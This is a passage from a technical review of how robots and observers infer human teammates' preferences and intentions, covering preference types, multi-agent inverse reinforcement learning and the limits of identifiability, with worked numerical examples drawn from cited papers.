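A robot's own actions can keep it from learning a person's preferences. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, give the example of a person and a robot handling three bowls and a cup. If the robot reaches for the cup, the person can only take a bowl, which reveals nothing about their preferences. If the robot takes a bowl, the person can still choose between a bowl and the cup. The team also earns three more points when the person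 handles the cup, because doing so is worth 10 points to the person and 7 to the robot.

### Grouping people into types

Estimating preferences separately for each person takes many runs. If most people work in one of a few ways, a robot can learn those ways in advance and only has to work out which one a new person follows. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for this, and *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tests a revised version with more people.

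Each type has a table with the probability of every action, by either member, given the action before it. The algorithm learns the tables from unlabelled sequences:

1. Fill k tables with random probabilities.
2. Assign each sequence to the table that makes it most probable.
3. Recalculate each table by counting the actions in the sequences assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sequence changes group.

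In the 2014 task, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. A simplified version has only two actions, "place" and "drill". One group places all three screws before any drilling. In that group's table, "place" follows "place" with probability 2/3, "drill" follows "place" with probability 1/3, and "drill" always follows "drill". The other group alternates, so each action always follows the other. A new sequence of three places and then three drills has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.15 under the first table and zero under the second.

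Counting can also fail to assign a person a type. If someone places two screws, has both drilled and then does the third, that sequence has a probability of zero under both tables, because neither group did exactly that. Starting every entry with a small count, like the prior in BTIL, would fix this.

Adding types always lets the tables fit the data better, so the 2014 version subtracts a penalty for each type. With six actions and 54 sequences, an extra type has to improve the log-likelihood by about 60 to be worth including. The search covered only 2 to 10 types, so it could not have found that everyone worked in the same way. The 2015 version instead stops adding types when doing so no longer makes the groups much tighter.

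The algorithm then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each type. It describes task states by features, adds up how much of each feature the demonstrators accumulated, and adjusts the feature weights until the best policy under the reward accumulates similar amounts. Suppose one feature is the number of placed screws still waiting for the drill, counted after every action. People who place all three screws first accumulate 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, and people who alternate accumulate 3. If the current policy alternates, the algorithm raises the weight on waiting screws to match the first group. The resulting reward reproduces the order of work but not necessarily the reason for it, which may have been to keep their hands away from a moving drill. The reward can include that reason only if the modeller has provided a suitable feature.

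Finally, the robot plans with a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, a model in which it can see the task state but not the person's type. The robot keeps a probability for each type, updates these probabilities as the person acts, and chooses actions that do well given its remaining uncertainty.

To collect demonstrations, the researchers had the person and the robot swap jobs. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that the robot can learn people's policy while they do their own job, but when they do the robot's job, they show what they would prefer the robot to do.

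Eighteen people each gave three demonstrations in 2014. The algorithm found two types, which an expert named "safe" (place all the screws before drilling) and "efficient" (drill each screw once it is in place). The researchers classified each person with a model trained on the other 17 people's data, and the results matched the expert's labels 96.5% of the time. They attribute this partly to the clear gap between the two types, so accuracy could be lower where working styles overlap.

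In another simulation, people increasingly departed from the placements they had demonstrated. A robot that had learned only from that one person did worse as the departures increased. The robot that used types was unaffected, because it had learned its reward from everyone in the group, and that reward covered more situations.

In the 2015 experiment, the 30 participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used learned types than when they specified its actions by hand. Learned types also made the team more efficient in trials where people had trouble specifying the right actions. The robot using learned types was more responsive to people's actions than one using a reward written by an expert. All three differences were significant at p < 0.01. These results show that types can make a robot more useful, but the experiment did not test whether each person's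 learned reward was correct.

### Preferences about sharing the work

Zhao and colleagues study preferences about a person's own part of the job. For example, someone unloading a dishwasher may want to handle the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot. The total reward is the sum of three parts:

R = R_task + R_robot + R_human

The task part rewards finished work. The robot part reflects which actions the robot does well, and the human part reflects which actions the person would rather do. The person knows all three, but the robot has to learn the human part. Because the parts are separate, a robot with a different gripper can replace R_robot and keep what an earlier robot learned about the person.

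For each candidate version of R_human, the robot works out the person's best action, assuming that the person expects the robot to make the ideal matching move. The candidate scores 0.9 if the person takes that action and 0.1 otherwise. The robot then multiplies the candidate's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Each choice multiplies the odds of a candidate that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Three such choices multiply the odds by about 11.

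The scores depend only on which action is best, so the robot learns little about how strong a preference is. In the simulations, the robot already had the possible reward values and only had to match them to actions.

The assumption about ideal matching moves can also fail. Suppose Alice wants to move a heavy object, which she can't do alone, but the robot has ignored her twice, so she settles for a light one. The robot assumes she expects its help, so it counts her choice as evidence that she prefers light objects.

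Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of their robot. One acts on its current estimate of the person's preferences, and the other also favours moves that will leave the person with an informative choice at the next step. In the simulated task, the team cleared three types of object, two of which needed both members, over six rounds. The researchers tested 100 random combinations of preferences. Each robot did best with a simulated person whose reasoning matched its assumptions. Both versions also did well when the simulated person's reasoning matched none of the robots' assumptions. However, a rival robot designed for people who teach it did better with people who were teaching.

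Seeking informative choices lowered reward in the first round and brought no significant benefit overall. It helped more in a second task, where one member baits an enemy ship while the other shoots. In one example, both prefer to be the bait, the person strongly and the robot slightly. A robot that takes the bait role at once forces the person to shoot and learns nothing about the person's preference. The information-seeking robot waits one turn and sees the person move into the bait position.

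Five people then tried four robots on an object-clearing task. The table shows the average share of the best possible reward earned in the third and final round.

| Robot | Share of best reward |
|---|---|
| Seeks informative choices | 86% |
| Acts on current estimate | 72% |
| Learns one combined reward | 62% |
| Expects the person to teach | 48% |

With five participants, one unusual person could account for a gap of this size, and Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests. They point out that R_human depends only on the person's own actions. It therefore cannot represent Alice wanting Rob to stay away from the glasses, which is the kind of preference that swapping jobs reveals.

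### Inferring a reward for every member

Using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the preferences of several team members requires an assumption about how they respond to one another. Suppose Alice and Rob both go to the left box. Alice values the left box at 2 and the right at 5, Rob values them at 6 and 1, and a box is worth nothing to anyone who arrives alone. Alice prefers the right box, but going there without Rob would earn her nothing. An observer studying only Alice would wrongly infer that she prefers the left one.

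In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) credit Natarajan and colleagues (2010) with the first inverse reinforcement learning method for several agents. The method assumes a central controller and judges behaviour by the average reward per step. If one controller chose both moves, "both left" shows that the pair together gain more on the left (8 against 6), but not what either of them wants. A controller would also never send them to different boxes by mistake, so when misaligned intentions lead them to different boxes, the method has to treat that as noise or infer a reward that explains it.

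*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) describes five versions of the problem for two players. One assumes that the players cooperate to maximise their total reward. Another assumes that they play the *Nash equilibrium* with the highest total reward, where a Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Under the Nash assumption, "both left" shows only that Alice would rather join Rob at the left box than stand alone at the right one. Many different rewards fit that conclusion.

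*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2019) allows for mistakes. In its equilibrium, members take turns revising their actions by softmax while the others' actions stay fixed. After many rounds, the probability of each combination of actions stops changing. The sensitivity λ works like β.

Suppose meeting at either box is worth 1 to each of them, Alice gets an extra 0.5 for going left, and λ is 2. The probabilities settle as follows:

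| | Rob left | Rob right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice left | 64% | 9% |
| Alice right | 3% | 24% | 

The pair meet on the left about 2.7 times as often as on the right, so an observer can infer that at least one of them favours the left box. When they end up at different boxes, Alice is the one on the left about 2.7 times as often as Rob is, so the preference is hers.

The algorithm searches for the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable under this equilibrium. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the algorithm outperformed MA-GAIL on cooperative navigation and communication tasks and on a competitive game of keep-away.

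Human teams can break this assumption too. In the example, Alice and Rob meet in 88% of runs. If a wall hid them from each other and they met in only 70%, the observer would estimate λ at 0.85 instead of 2, mistaking the effect of the wall for carelessness or less interest in meeting.

| Method | Assumed response to teammates | How a human team may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | One controller chooses for everybody | Members choose separately and may head for different boxes |
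| Lin and colleagues, cooperative version | Members maximise their total reward | Someone may put their own comfort first |
| Lin and colleagues, Nash version | Each member correctly expects what the other will do | New partners often expect the wrong thing |
| Yu and colleagues | Members keep adjusting to each other's actions, with some mistakes | Members may not see each other, or may commit early |
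| Zhao and colleagues | The person expects an ideal move from the robot | People learn that the robot often makes a different one |

### Unable or unwilling

All these methods can mistake inability for a preference. *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes, 2017) lists ability, experience and personal preference as reasons someone may favour one way of dividing the work. If Alice never takes the bag by the window, she may dislike going to the window or be unable to lift the bag.

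Suppose an observer wants to know why a team member avoids lifting a bag. The observer starts with a 0.1 probability that she can't lift it, 0.2 that she can but would rather not, and 0.7 that she doesn't mind. In these three cases, she would avoid the bag on any one occasion with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.2. After she has avoided it three times, the probability of inability is 0.48 and that of unwillingness is 0.49. Seeing her avoid it again would only slowly separate these two explanations. A better test is to make the consequences of leaving the bag bad enough that she would lift it with probability 0.9 if she were able to. If she lifts it, the observer can rule out inability. If she still leaves it, the probability of inability rises to 0.90.

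In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) estimate ability directly. They represent a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to chop vegetables. After each task, their program samples 500 possible lists, plans how the team would have acted under each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If it keeps 100 lists and 80 of them include chopping, it gives that capability a probability of 0.8.

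This works well when the plan follows closely from what people can do. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the error fell almost to zero within five tasks. In a version of *Overcooked* with 10 capabilities, estimates of about a fifth of them were still wrong after five tasks. The program assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner, but for two of the three partner types it proposed conflicting actions about as often as before. Knowing what a partner can do does not show which of several workable plans the partner will choose.

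Fifteen people then played 15 games each, with some actions disabled. The original program compared each game with one plan per list and rarely found a match. A second version compared each game with up to 50 varied plans.

| Disabled actions | Error, one plan | Error, varied plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cutting and delivering | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handling plates and delivering | 0.46 | 0.27 |

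Allowing for varied plans clearly helped, but the remaining errors of 0.29 and 0.27 are large. They are barely lower than the 0.30 that a program would get by assuming the partner could do everything. That program would be wrong about three of the ten capabilities in each case, either the three kinds of vegetable or the two plates and delivery.

The method also avoids the hardest part of telling inability from unwillingness by assuming that the reward is known, including any preferences over actions. If Alice dislikes an action and the reward leaves that out, the program may infer that she is unable to do it. The method also assumes that partners correct the robot whenever its action conflicts with their plan, which a polite or busy person may not do. It compares sequences of task states, in which a failed attempt to lift a bag looks the same as standing still. A recording that included attempted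 actions would show that the person was willing.

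## What demonstrations alone cannot determine

More recordings would eventually show whether a team member is unable or unwilling to lift a bag. Other questions would remain unanswered even with unlimited recordings, because two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour in every recorded situation. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind the researcher collects would determine it uniquely. When it isn't, the researcher needs a different kind of data or an assumption that can't be tested with the existing data.

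### The names of the intentions

An algorithm that learns five intentions without labels numbers them arbitrarily. The five numbers can correspond to the five targets in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, all of which fit the recordings equally well. If the algorithm learns a separate model for Rob, the two models together can be numbered in 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways.

How the intentions are numbered doesn't affect predictions of anyone's next move, but it matters to a coach that compares members' intentions. If intention 2 means the left box in Alice's model and the right box in Rob's, the coach will report agreement when both have intention 2, even though they are heading for different boxes. With five intentions, four labelled moments per member are in principle enough to fix the names, provided each shows a different intention, because the fifth follows by elimination. More labels are still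 useful because they also improve the learned model.

The uniqueness proof by Seo and Unhelkar uses an occupancy measure that includes the subtask the member was pursuing. An unlabelled recording leaves out the subtask, so the proof does not show that such a recording can determine the subtasks' names.

The number of intentions is also uncertain. An algorithm could split "go to the left box" into two intentions with identical policies and fit the data just as well. Modellers usually choose the smaller number because it makes the model simpler.

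### What three moves in a row reveal

Unlabelled recordings can determine a good deal about intentions, apart from their names. If intentions change with fixed probabilities and each action depends only on the current intention, the behaviour model is a *hidden Markov model*. But if Alice is equally likely to start with either of two targets, an observer who sees one move per run learns only that she goes left half the time.

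Two moves per run are still not enough. Alice might be clumsy but persistent, moving towards her target with probability 0.8 and keeping it with probability 0.9, or she might be accurate but fickle, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.725. In both cases, two successive moves go the same way 64.4% of the time. A third move tells these apart, because the first and third moves agree 61.5% of the time if she is persistent and 56.5% if she is fickle.

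The same reasoning extends to more intentions. The joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines a hidden Markov model, up to renaming the intentions, if every intention occurs and the intentions differ enough. They differ enough if no intention's action probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights, and the same holds for the probabilities of the next intention. If there are too few actions for the action probabilities to meet this condition, sequences of several actions can often be used instead of single actions. Allman, Rhodes and Matias (2008) study when such hidden structures are identifiable in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*.

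The condition on the next intention fails if Alice picks a new target at random before every step. Her moves are then independent, so a model with a single intention and a 50:50 policy fits perfectly. The result also assumes that the probabilities stay the same. In the box task, they change with the positions of people and boxes, so the observer needs to see similar states many times or have a rule that links different states.

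### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning has an ambiguity of its own. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a reward R has the same best policies as the altered reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 10 beside the window and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. When Alice steps to the window, the altered reward gives her an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. When she leaves at the next step, she loses 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later. The detour has gained her nothing. An analyst reading this reward would think that she likes the window, although it never affects what she does.

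Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. They assume that the person chooses by softmax, with a known amount of randomness λ (the inverse of the sensitivity β), and that the observer knows the policy exactly. The rewards that fit are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(s), the value of being in state s, can be any function at all. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. If the observer treats Rob as part of the environment, the small version of the box task has 38,988 states with six actions each, or 233,928 rewards. Alice's policy supplies five independent numbers per state, which leaves 38,988 unknown.

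This ambiguity causes no errors until something changes, such as the floor plan. On the old plan, the algorithm may have stored the bonus for reaching the window as a reward of 9 for stepping left from a certain spot. If a step left from there now leads to a storeroom, the step still earns the bonus, but the loss for leaving the window no longer cancels it. The algorithm will then wrongly predict that Alice prefers the storeroom.

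### Changing the task to find the reward

The reward is hard to recover because a choice reflects both what Alice gets now and what she expects later. Suppose one action gives her a reward r now and w at the next step, and the alternative gives her nothing. With λ = 1, the log-odds that she chooses the action are r + γw. If γ is 0.9 and she chooses it 87% of the time, r and w could both be 1, or r could be 1.9 and w zero, or r could be 0.1 and w 2. With γ = 0.5, she would choose the action 82%, 87% and 75% of the time in these three cases, so a second set of choices made with that γ can distinguish them.

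An experimenter cannot control how patient Alice is, but can tell her that each run may end at random after any step. If the chance of ending is 50%, someone who maximises expected reward will give the next reward half the weight they otherwise would.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or two sets of task dynamics, is enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The reward must be the same in both tasks, and the tasks must be *value-distinguishing*, meaning that no pair of non-constant value functions, one for each task, can account for the same rewards. This condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Cao and colleagues warn that when two tasks barely meet the condition, small errors in the measured policies cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement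 Learning* (2022) extends this approach to three experts in different environments.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second task. At the last step, Alice has no future to consider, so her choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known value of the final state. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that does not change over time is then identifiable up to a constant, if people could be in any state after some fixed number of steps and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. In a task without chance, it is enough that the person can stay put at the start, can reach every state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 steps. This also requires people to respond to the deadline as the model assumes. Someone who ignores it until the last few seconds would appear to have a different reward.

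*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes *experimental* ambiguities, which a new environment can remove, from *representational* ones, which come only from how the reward is written. For example, adding 5 to every reward or doubling them all does not change which policy is best, so the ambiguity between these rewards is representational. If a learner can observe someone in any environment it chooses, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but a researcher with one room and a few heavy boxes has far fewer environments to choose from.

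### Belief against value

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the top-left box is still in place, and that fetching it would be worth 10 to her. The expected value of going there is 5, the same as if she were certain the box was there and valued it at 5, or thought there was a 25% chance and valued it at 20. We can therefore infer only the product of the probability and the value from her choices.

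The remedy is to change what she can see. If she gets a clear view of the box, its expected value rises from 5 to 10 in the first case and stays at 5 in the second. If each step subtracts 1 from that value, she would accept a detour of up to 10 steps in the first case but only 5 in the second. This works only if seeing the box changes her belief but not how much she wants it.

In a team, demonstrations alone also can't separate how much someone values a goal from how likely she thinks her partner is to join her. Alice may value the left box at 8 and give Rob a 50% chance of joining her there, or value it at 5 and give him an 80% chance. The expected value is 4 either way. If Rob is already standing at the box, an observer can infer its value to Alice directly from her choices.

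Economists have the same difficulty with competing firms. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) notes that *exclusion restrictions* can identify parts of payoffs or beliefs. Such a restriction requires something that affects one but not the other. For instance, the experimenter could pay Rob a bonus for the left box, tell Alice about it and give her no share. If she then goes left more often, the bonus must have changed what she expects Rob to do, unless she also cares about his earnings.

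### Preference against faulty planning

So far, we have assumed that Alice pursues what she values reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p that turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward.

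If Alice always starts with the farthest box, three explanations fit every action she takes: she may like that box and plan well, she may hate it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and just follow a rule.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They then construct three absurd accounts of any policy:

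- The person has a reward of zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs the policy.
- The person receives 1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the best immediate reward.
- The person receives −1 for each prescribed action and 0 for any other, and always takes the worst immediate reward.

Running the planner on the reward in any correct account of Alice produces her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three absurd accounts. The absurd accounts therefore can't be much longer than the shortest correct account, so a preference for short programs does not rule them out. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so simplicity is not enough to determine whether Alice likes the farthest box or hates it.

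The argument depends on the choice of programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account is only one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that a sensible account must specify exactly how large each human bias is, and that people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

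Watching Alice in more tasks does not necessarily help, because the account with both signs reversed predicts the same actions in every task. The researcher also needs to assume something about what people are likely to want or how they fall short of it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. The softmax is one, since under it people choose better options more often than worse ones. In a removal job, the assumption that Alice would rather deliver a box than drop it is hard to dispute. If the researcher asks Alice what she wants, they must still assume something about how her answers relate to her preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can alter what people report about their own values.

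### A stag hunt that fits many games

With two or more people, rewards are ambiguous in another way. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a one-shot stag hunt, in which each player chooses stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. Suppose Alice and Rob each get 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare and 0 if they choose differently. There are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, "both stag" and "both hare".

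An observer who doesn't know these payoffs sees both players choose stag every time. If this is an equilibrium, Alice would not gain by switching to hare on her own, and neither would Rob. That gives two inequalities for eight unknown payoffs. The *feasible reward set* contains every combination of payoffs that satisfies them. Freihaut and Ramponi give two members of this set, with Alice's payoff first in each pair:

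| Game 1 | Rob: stag | Rob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| Game 2 | Rob: stag | Rob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Alice: hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Game 1, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so "both hare" is no longer an equilibrium. In Game 2, it is also an equilibrium for one player to choose stag and the other hare. If Rob starts hunting hare, Alice should switch to hare too in the true game, where doing so gives her a payoff of 1 instead of 0, but she should keep hunting stag in Games 1 and 2.

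The set contains even less informative rewards. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that if every payoff is zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the rewards that explain every equilibrium of the true game, but finding even one equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, and the observer usually sees only one.

Some methods for imitating teams avoid the question by assuming a unique equilibrium, as Seo and Unhelkar note. This assumption fails if the recordings include both pairs who hunt stag and pairs who hunt hare. A more direct remedy is to have Rob choose hare in some runs, with Alice's knowledge, and record how she responds.

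### When mistakes make the equilibrium unique

Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which gives each player a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to λ times the entropy of their choices. A player's best response is then a softmax, so every action occurs some of the time, and the probability of choosing stag rises smoothly with the partner's probability of choosing it.

In the true game, stag is worth 3 more than hare if the partner chooses stag and 1 less if the partner chooses hare. As the partner moves from certain hare to certain stag, the advantage of stag therefore rises by 4. The steepest slope of a softmax between two options is a quarter of the change in advantage divided by λ, or 1/λ here. If both players' responses are shallow enough, the two response curves can cross only once, and there is only one equilibrium. With λ = 2 for Alice and 1 for Rob, they choose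 stag with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.89. (Freihaut and Ramponi print 0.5 for the first player, which fits their figures only if it means 1/λ.)

Regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium only if λ is large enough. If λ is 0.2 for both players, the stag-hunt game has three equilibria, in which each player chooses stag with probability 0.01, 0.17 or 1.00. Players who make few mistakes have a small λ, so they can still settle on either stag or hare.

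With a single noisy equilibrium, the observer gets equations instead of inequalities. Let x be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the partner chooses stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the partner chooses hare. If both players have the same payoffs, their choices imply

0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

which gives an x of about 3 and a y of about 1. This rules out Game 1, where y is −1, and Game 2, where x is 0. But the calculation works only because the observer knows both values of λ and they differ. If λ is 1 for both players, each chooses stag with probability 0.94 and the two equations are the same. The observer then can't tell whether y is 1 and x is 3.0, or y is 10 and x is 3.6.

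Knowing x and y is not enough to determine the payoffs. Suppose "both stag" is worth 0 to each player and choosing hare against a stag hunter is worth −3, with the other payoffs unchanged. x is still 3 and y still 1, so Alice and Rob behave exactly as before, but now they would both be better off if they both hunted hare. Their behaviour alone does not show whether they have settled on the outcome that is better for them.

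### Only the average over the partner's actions

The stag hunt is an instance of a general limit. Alice chooses her action without controlling Rob's, so her choices depend on the average of her reward over what he might do:

R̃(s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

Here ν(b | s) is the probability that Rob takes action b in state s. The methods of Cao and colleagues can recover at most this average. In the box task, each state has 36 joint actions, and so 36 possible rewards for Alice, but her policy in that state gives only five independent numbers.

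The average is enough to predict Alice as long as Rob keeps behaving the same way. If he starts going right more often, the average changes, and the observer needs the separate rewards to work out the new average. Rewards for rare combinations are the hardest to estimate. Freihaut and Ramponi's error bound divides by the probability of Rob's action twice, once using its true value and once using its estimate. If he takes an action 1% of the time, the bound multiplies the errors by about 10,000.

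They find an exception for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. In these games, the reward can be identified up to a constant. But a heavy box is worth something only if both Alice and Rob come to it, so its value can't be split into a part for each person's move.

### How many different partners it takes

Liu and Lin work out how much variation would remove both the ambiguity from potentials and the one from averaging over the partner. Changing the task dynamics removes the first and changing the partner's policy removes the second, and for an unrestricted reward neither can replace the other. With M states and B possible partner actions, the researcher needs two sets of dynamics and at least

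(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

partner policies, rounded up. With two states and two partner actions, the number is three. With the 38,988 states and six actions of the box task, it is seven. If Alice's reward depends on Rob only through one feature, such as whether he is lifting, three partners are enough, and one set of dynamics can do, though perhaps with a few more partners.

These small numbers depend on strong assumptions. Alice's reward and discount factor must stay the same with every partner, and the researcher must know the discount factor and the distribution of her random errors. Each partner must take every action with nonzero probability in every state. Alice must also know how each partner tends to behave, so she would need to practice with all seven before the recordings begin.

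The partners must also differ enough in how they behave. Three robots that go left with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be enough in number but reveal almost nothing. Liu and Lin show that if the differences between partners become ten times smaller, the researcher needs about 100 times as much data to measure how the reward depends on one partner, and about 10,000 times as much if the reward depends on what two teammates do together.

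This problem appears in data on two US airlines, American and Southwest, covering 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the most precise estimate of an effect that depended on the rival had an interval 52.7 units wide, while the observed behaviour had a range of only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Recordings in which Rob almost always follows Alice would have the same weakness.

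Other recent results concern opponents rather than teammates. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the payoffs depend on d unknown weights. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations, and the weights are identifiable only if d of these equations are independent. Two players with six actions each could therefore reveal at most 10 weights, although the game has 36 payoffs. If the condition fails, the method estimates the set of payoffs that fit the behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates how reliably the players choose the better option. It requires a similar condition, a fixed overall size for the weights, and at least one action that a player chooses more often than another, because players who choose every action equally often may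 be either indifferent or careless.

Several papers set a weaker goal than recovering the true reward. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the entire set of payoffs that fit the observed play. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for one reward per agent under which the observed actions score better than the alternatives, given what the agent expects the others to do, but does not claim that this reward is the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that produces nearly the same responses to another player, and finds that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to infer even such a reward.

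### A convention or a shared taste

Suppose Alice and Rob start with the left box in every recorded run. They may both prefer it. Alternatively, neither may have a preference, and each may go left only because the other does, a habit that began by chance in the first run. The recordings would be the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

Observing Alice with new partners can help to distinguish a preference from a convention. Suppose she would start towards the left box with probability 0.9 if she prefers it, and with probability 0.5 if she only had a convention with Rob. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand and she starts left with three new partners in a row, the probability of a preference rises to 0.85. The partners must have no shared history with her, and she must move before she can see which way they are going. Even then, the convention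 may not be limited to one pair. If everyone at the company starts on the left, new colleagues will behave as if they all liked the left box.

Another test is to have Rob visibly set off to the right. If Alice has no preference, she should follow him at once. If she prefers the left box, she may hesitate, or follow only when the right box is close. A manager who wants to change the routine needs to know whether it reflects a convention or a preference, because a single announcement can replace a convention but would not change what Alice prefers.

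### Reading a mind or reacting to a position

Alice often goes to the box nearest Rob. She may have inferred his target from his movements, or she may follow a simple rule of going to whichever box is nearest him. As long as Rob takes direct routes, his target is usually the nearest box, so the two explanations predict the same moves.

A wall can show whether Alice infers Rob's target or follows a rule of moving toward the box nearest him. Suppose the wall forces Rob to pass close to the right box on his way to the left one, and Alice can see the wall. If she infers his target from his route, she may keep going left, but the rule would send her toward the right box as he passes it. A stricter test is to give Rob a false belief. If someone removes a box behind his back while Alice is watching, she can expect him to walk to the empty spot only if she keeps track of what he knows.

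Each test rules out only particular rules. If Alice passes the wall test, she may still be following a better rule, such as "go where Rob has been heading for the last five steps". Any inference she makes from her past observations amounts to a rule that turns them into actions, so a long enough list of rules could reproduce it. The observer can only show that a short list fails and that a model with beliefs better predicts her actions in new situations.

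### When an ambiguity does no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a researcher doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises this by grouping rewards that would produce the same data, so the data can identify the right group but not the right reward within it.

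Which ambiguities matter therefore depends on the intended use. An observer can predict how Alice and Rob will behave next week with the same boxes and floor plan without knowing whether they have a convention or a shared taste, but someone planning to replace Rob with a robot needs to know. Similarly, reversing the signs of both Alice's reward and her planner makes no difference to a coach that only forecasts her moves, but a robot that used the reversed reward to help her would do the opposite of what she wants.

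Before collecting more data, a researcher can check whether the ambiguity matters by building two or three models that fit the recordings equally well but explain them differently, and using each for the intended purpose. If the models lead to the same warnings or robot actions, the ambiguity does not need to be resolved. If they don't, the next recordings should cover the situations in which the results differ.

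| What stays open | What would settle it | Cost | Harmless when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the intentions | A labelled example of all but one intention per member | A few interruptions or replays | Only the next action matters |
| Rewards altered by a potential | The same person under different dynamics, discounting or deadlines | More conditions, and the reward must stay the same | The task does not change |
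| Belief or value | Letting the person see what was uncertain | Extra runs with controlled views | People will have the same information |
| Preference or faulty planning | An assumption about what people want or how they err | No data can confirm it | Nobody acts on the inferred preference |
| Which game the team is playing | Runs in which a partner departs from the usual choice | Deliberately poor teamwork in some runs | Nobody will depart from it |
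| Rewards for each partner action | Several partners with clearly different habits | Practice and recordings with each partner | The partner's habits stay the same |
| Convention or shared taste | New partners, or a partner who visibly chooses differently | Recruiting people with no shared history | The same pair keeps its routine |
| Partner's mind or position | Layouts and false beliefs that separate the two | Specially designed runs, which rule out only some rules | Position and target keep matching |

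## Testing whether the inferred states are right

An algorithm can infer the wrong intention even when the recordings contain enough information to find the right one. To measure how often this happens, a tester compares the algorithm's inferences with the best available record of what people intended, using runs not used in training. The result depends heavily on the tester's choice of runs and method of counting errors.

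### Hold out whole teams

Setting aside single time steps makes the test far too easy. Alice's target at step 12 is usually the same as at steps 11 and 13, so an algorithm trained on those steps can usually get step 12 right by copying the target from them. Setting aside whole runs is better, but the algorithm may still have learned Alice's habits from her other runs.

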